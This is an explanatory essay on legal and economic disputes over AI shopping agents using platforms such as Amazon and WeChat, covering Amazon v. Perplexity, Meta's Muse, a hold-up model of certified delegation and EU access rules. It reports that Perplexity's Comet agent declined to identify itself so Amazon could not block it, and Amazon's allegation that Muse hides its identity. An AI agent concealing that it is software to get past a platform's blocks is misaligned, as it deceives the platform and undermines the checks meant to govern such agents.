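Tencent has a commercial reason to keep rivals out because it is building a competing product, an assistant inside WeChat called Xiaowei. Thorbecke's opinion column *Can WeChat become China’s killer AI app?* notes that Tencent confirmed on June 22 that a small group was testing it. 黄 cites Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that privacy and security problems would require better models before WeChat could offer such an agent to its huge user base. Tencent's caution with its own agent suggests that the security concern is also real.

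### Amazon against Perplexity

The American dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's launch that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Browsers normally send websites a short label that identifies them. Perplexity decided against a label that would reveal when an AI agent was active. Such a label would have let Amazon block the assistant.

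Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, explains that she relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. The court in that case held a company liable for continuing to send messages through users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

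In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and overturned it on August 4. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the judges asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The *Power Ventures* decision didn't settle this question because the court there had assumed access without discussing it.

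A federal appeals court lifted a court ban that Amazon had won against Perplexity's AI shopping tools. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* called the decision the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. The court said a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

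The ruling doesn't give customers a right to use an agent. Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

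Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

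Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the judge's latest ruling removed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

The August ruling may protect only some agents, because it depended on where Comet runs. An agent that logs in to a shop from its maker's servers would contact the shop's computers directly, so a court could treat the maker as the one gaining access, even if the customer gave the same instruction.

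### Security or pretext

The same September report covered a second conflict, in which Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse is one of the outside tools that Shopify lets merchants connect, so the agent has official access to one shop platform while another blocks it.

Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages.

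Perplexity argues that users should be free to choose their AI. It called the lawsuit an attempt to stop customers from using software that doesn't look at Amazon's advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported part of Perplexity's case, urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. That position is narrower than claiming a right to use any agent in any account.

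The broader argument for agent makers is that a person may delegate what she may do herself, just as a shopper can send a friend to the store with a list. The comparison is weakened by scale, since an agent can check ten thousand prices in an hour. The argument is weaker still on a social network, because an agent that summarizes a user's messages also reads what her friends wrote, and they never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu treat this as a reason for stricter standards on social platforms.

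A platform can have both security and commercial motives, so examining each objection is more useful than guessing at the company's real motive. An access token that the customer can revoke would answer the objection about stored passwords, and a label would answer the one about hidden agents, but neither would bring back lost advertising. If a platform keeps refusing after an agent maker has solved the security problems, the remaining reasons are probably commercial. Letting its own assistant perform an action it had closed to others would also suggest a commercial motive. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

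### Platform control, user control and certified delegation

Zhang and Xu compare three ways to settle who decides whether an agent may use a platform. Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent. Under user control, the account holder has a protected right to use one. Under certified delegation, an agent that meets a published safety standard gets protected access, and the platform may still refuse agents that don't meet it.

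One objection to platform control is that a platform's power to veto agents discourages investment in them. Suppose an agent maker could bring in 1.5 million dollars in revenue by adapting its agent to a shop platform, at a cost of 1 million. Once the maker has spent the money, the platform can demand 1 million for access. The maker will pay, because keeping 500,000 dollars of the revenue is better than getting nothing, but it will lose 500,000 dollars overall. A maker that expects this won't adapt its agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

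In the model, the user, the agent maker and the platform invest amounts *u*, *a* and *p* before they bargain. With the baseline numbers, they jointly produce a value of

*V* = 10 × *u*⁰·² × *a*⁰·³ × *p*⁰·²⁵

The agent also creates an expected cost for the platform and outsiders, such as fraud or leaked data, which falls as its maker invests more:

*K* = 0.15 ÷ (1 + 2*a*)

The three parties divide *V* − *K* by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join the project.

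The control rule changes what the user and the agent maker could achieve without the platform's cooperation. Under platform control they could achieve nothing, because the platform would block the agent. Under user control they could achieve 2.5 × *u*⁰·² × *a*⁰·³, which is 2.5 when *u* and *a* are both 1. In that case, the user and the maker each receive about 0.42 (a sixth of 2.5) more than under platform control, and the platform receives about 0.83 less. The user's and maker's gains grow with *u* and *a*, so both have more reason to invest under user control.

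But user control leaves part of the risk to others. If the maker spends more on safety, it pays the whole expense but gets only a third of the reduction in *K*. Certified delegation therefore sets a maximum for *K*. An agent at or below the maximum is treated as it would be under user control, and any other agent falls under platform control. In the baseline, the best maximum is 0.0305, which the maker meets by investing 1.96.

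Zhang and Xu also ran the model with two other sets of numbers, one meant to resemble online shopping and one a closed social network. In the second, the platform's investment matters more, the agent's matters less and the initial risk is higher. Lost welfare is the shortfall from the best outcome the model allows:

| Simulated result | Online shopping | Closed social network |
|---|---|---|
| Lost welfare under platform control | 20.2% | 17.4% |
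| Lost welfare under certified delegation | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Agent maker's investment under platform control, relative to the ideal | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| Agent maker's investment under certified delegation, relative to the ideal | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| Yearly gain from replacing platform control with user control | $0.52 billion | $0.07 billion |
| Further yearly gain from certification | $2.80 billion | $1.05 billion |

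### How much the simulations support

Zhang and Xu chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The dollar figures are based on assumed market values of $50 billion a year for shopping and $30 billion a year for the social network. Zhang and Xu name the two settings after the Amazon and WeChat disputes, but warn against drawing conclusions about the real companies from the results.

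Even under the model's assumptions, the veto does only modest harm. In the baseline, giving users control of access raises the maker's investment from 1.01 to 1.08, compared with an ideal of 1.89, and reduces lost welfare from 19.5 to 17.5 percent. Most of the loss remains because, whoever controls access, each party pays for its whole investment but receives only part of the value it creates.

Certification does much better, at 9.5 percent, but the reason may not hold in practice. The model uses a single quantity, *a*, for everything the agent maker invests, so a maker that spends more to meet the safety standard automatically makes its agent more useful. In the shopping simulation, extra productive investment accounts for 3.73 billion dollars of gains and lower risk for only 0.05 billion. A real safety standard might require audit logs and faster revocation, which don't make an agent better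 at shopping. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the model can't separate investment in safety from investment in usefulness.

The standard also has to set the right maximum for *K*. In the baseline, certified delegation beats both alternatives only if that maximum is between 0.022 and 0.047. A higher maximum requires almost nothing that the maker wouldn't do anyway, and a lower one makes compliance cost more than it is worth. Even at the best setting, the maker would have to invest more than is in its own interest, so Zhang and Xu suggest the scheme might need subsidies or lower access fees.

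They checked four predictions in 14 variants of the model:

| Prediction | Variants that support it |
|---|---|
| The agent maker invests less under platform control than under user control | 14 of 14 |
| The best certified delegation beats both alternatives | 13 of 14 |
| Some conditions favour user control and others platform control | 11 of 14 |
| A higher initial risk calls for a stricter standard | 11 of 14 |

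Zhang and Xu prove the first prediction from the model's assumptions, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. All 14 variants also keep the model's basic design, including the single quantity for usefulness and safety. The paper still contains a drafting note to update the list of variants if it doesn't match the simulation code, so readers can't be sure which variants Zhang and Xu ran.

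The baseline results have errors too. The paper reports *V* as 12.39, but its formula gives about 16.8 with the ideal investments it lists. It reports a risk cost of 0.020 for the certified agent, but the formula for that cost gives 0.0305. Solving the equations again for the ideal case reproduces the published welfare total of 10.90, so the percentages may be right even though some of the figures beside them are wrong.

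The hold-up argument doesn't depend on these numbers, and a related model supports it. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, studies developers whose agents run on a platform that can later raise fees, change its certification rules or favour its own agent. Developers who expect this invest less. Xie proposes a right to leave, which lets a developer take records of its agent's work to another platform. The platform can still change its rules, as it may need to when a tool becomes unsafe. Xie also finds that a platform can be too open if moving these records causes enough duplicated work or security costs.

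### Who certifies, and how to appeal

Certified delegation shifts the dispute from who may refuse an agent to who sets the standard. Zhang and Xu discuss three possible certifiers:

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Knows its own systems, fraud patterns and limits | Can use safety rules to raise rivals' costs |
| The state | Has legal authority and no competing product | May update its rules too slowly and lack technical detail |
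| Independent auditors under public oversight | Separate the technical judgement from the platform's interests | Cost money and can come under the influence of those they judge |

They accept certification by the platform for low-risk uses where the platform has little reason to exclude anyone, but prefer independent auditors where the platform competes with agent makers. By that test, neither Amazon nor Tencent should certify other companies' agents. Auditors also need oversight, because if agent makers choose and pay them, a lenient auditor will attract more business.

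An agent would have to show that it stays within the user's permission, stops when she revokes it, respects rate limits, collects only the data it needs and keeps reliable logs. It would also have to disclose that it is software whenever that matters to the platform or the people it deals with. An agent that hid its identity in the way Amazon alleges would probably fail.

A certificate, like a permission, would cover only particular tasks, and the platform would not have to allow direct execution of them. Zhang and Xu still want an additional confirmation for irreversible transfers and other high-risk actions, so the platform could cap a certified agent's refunds or hold its payments. The platform would lose only the right to refuse the agent merely because it is software.

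The platform could also suspend a certified agent for documented faults, such as breaking a rate limit or ignoring a revoked permission. In an emergency it could do so immediately, but Zhang and Xu would limit the suspension's length and require logged technical reasons. In less urgent cases, the agent's maker would get notice, a chance to fix the fault and an appeal.

Suppose a shop platform suspends an agent for sending 5,000 requests a minute against a limit of 240. If the platform gives the agent's maker these figures, the maker can check them against its logs, fix a retry loop and apply again. If the platform cites only "security reasons", the maker doesn't know what to fix. Full details could help an attacker in some cases, so the platform might publish a general reason and give the evidence only to the maker and the certifier.

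### What EU access rules require

EU law does not give account holders a general right to use an agent. The Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, comes closest for assistants on phones. It applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies' services work, free of charge, with the same operating system or virtual assistant features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them, and they must be strictly necessary and proportionate.

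If a gatekeeper's own assistant can use a function of the phone, a rival assistant can claim access to it too. But this duty concerns the phone's operating system and assistant. It doesn't oblige a shop or messaging app to carry out the rival's instructions inside a customer's account, so it would not by itself require Amazon's store to admit Muse. The Act also gives users a right to move their data, but Zhang and Xu point out that a platform can export a user's data and still ban agents from operating her account.

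Banks have a stricter duty under current EU payment law. They must let licensed payment services see a customer's account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. A bank may refuse only for objective and documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must tell the customer and report the refusal to the regulator. This arrangement closely resembles certified delegation, with the licence as the certificate. It helps an agent only if the agent acts through a licensed firm, and it covers only payment accounts.

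### Who bears the loss

Zhang and Xu want responsibility for a mistake to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent it. They present this as a principle, not as current law, and don't divide it by tier. Applied to the five tiers, it could work like this:

| Tier | Agent maker pays if | Account holder pays if | Platform pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | The agent went beyond its instructions | Her instruction was wrong | It accepted a revoked token |
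| Limited execution | The agent made a mistake within the caps | She gave a wrong instruction within the caps | It let the agent exceed the caps |
| Draft-only submission | The agent hid or falsified something she could not check | She released a draft with a visible mistake | It let the agent release the draft |
| Platform-confirmed execution | The agent gave a false reason that misled her | She approved an accurate prompt | The prompt was wrong, or the platform reused her approval |
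| No agent access | The agent got around the closure | She told it to do so | Its own check on the action failed |

Under today's contracts, the account holder may bear more of the responsibility for an agent's mistakes. Shopify, for example, makes merchants responsible for the mistakes of AI tools they connect. The reasoning that helped Perplexity could also count against its users, because if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon can argue that she also broke its terms. In a message to Muse users, Amazon pointed out that customers had agreed to its conditions. The Ninth Circuit did not decide who pays for an agent's mistakes.

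The merchant would bear many losses even if the law favoured her. If a faulty agent wastes 480 dollars on refunds in a day without exceeding its cap, suing its maker would cost far more than she could recover. Zhang and Xu suggest insurance, fast dispute resolution and bonds (money that agent makers deposit in advance to cover claims). She could collect quickly from a bond, provided the logs show that the agent ignored her instructions.

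Liability also influences which tier a platform chooses. If a platform pays for every loss under limited execution but for none from actions the account holder has confirmed, it will save money by asking her to confirm everything, including 20-dollar refunds. If it must also pay for confirmed mistakes, it may close the action to agents. It would have less reason to do either if it paid only for its own failures, such as a cap that didn't work or a prompt that showed the wrong payee.
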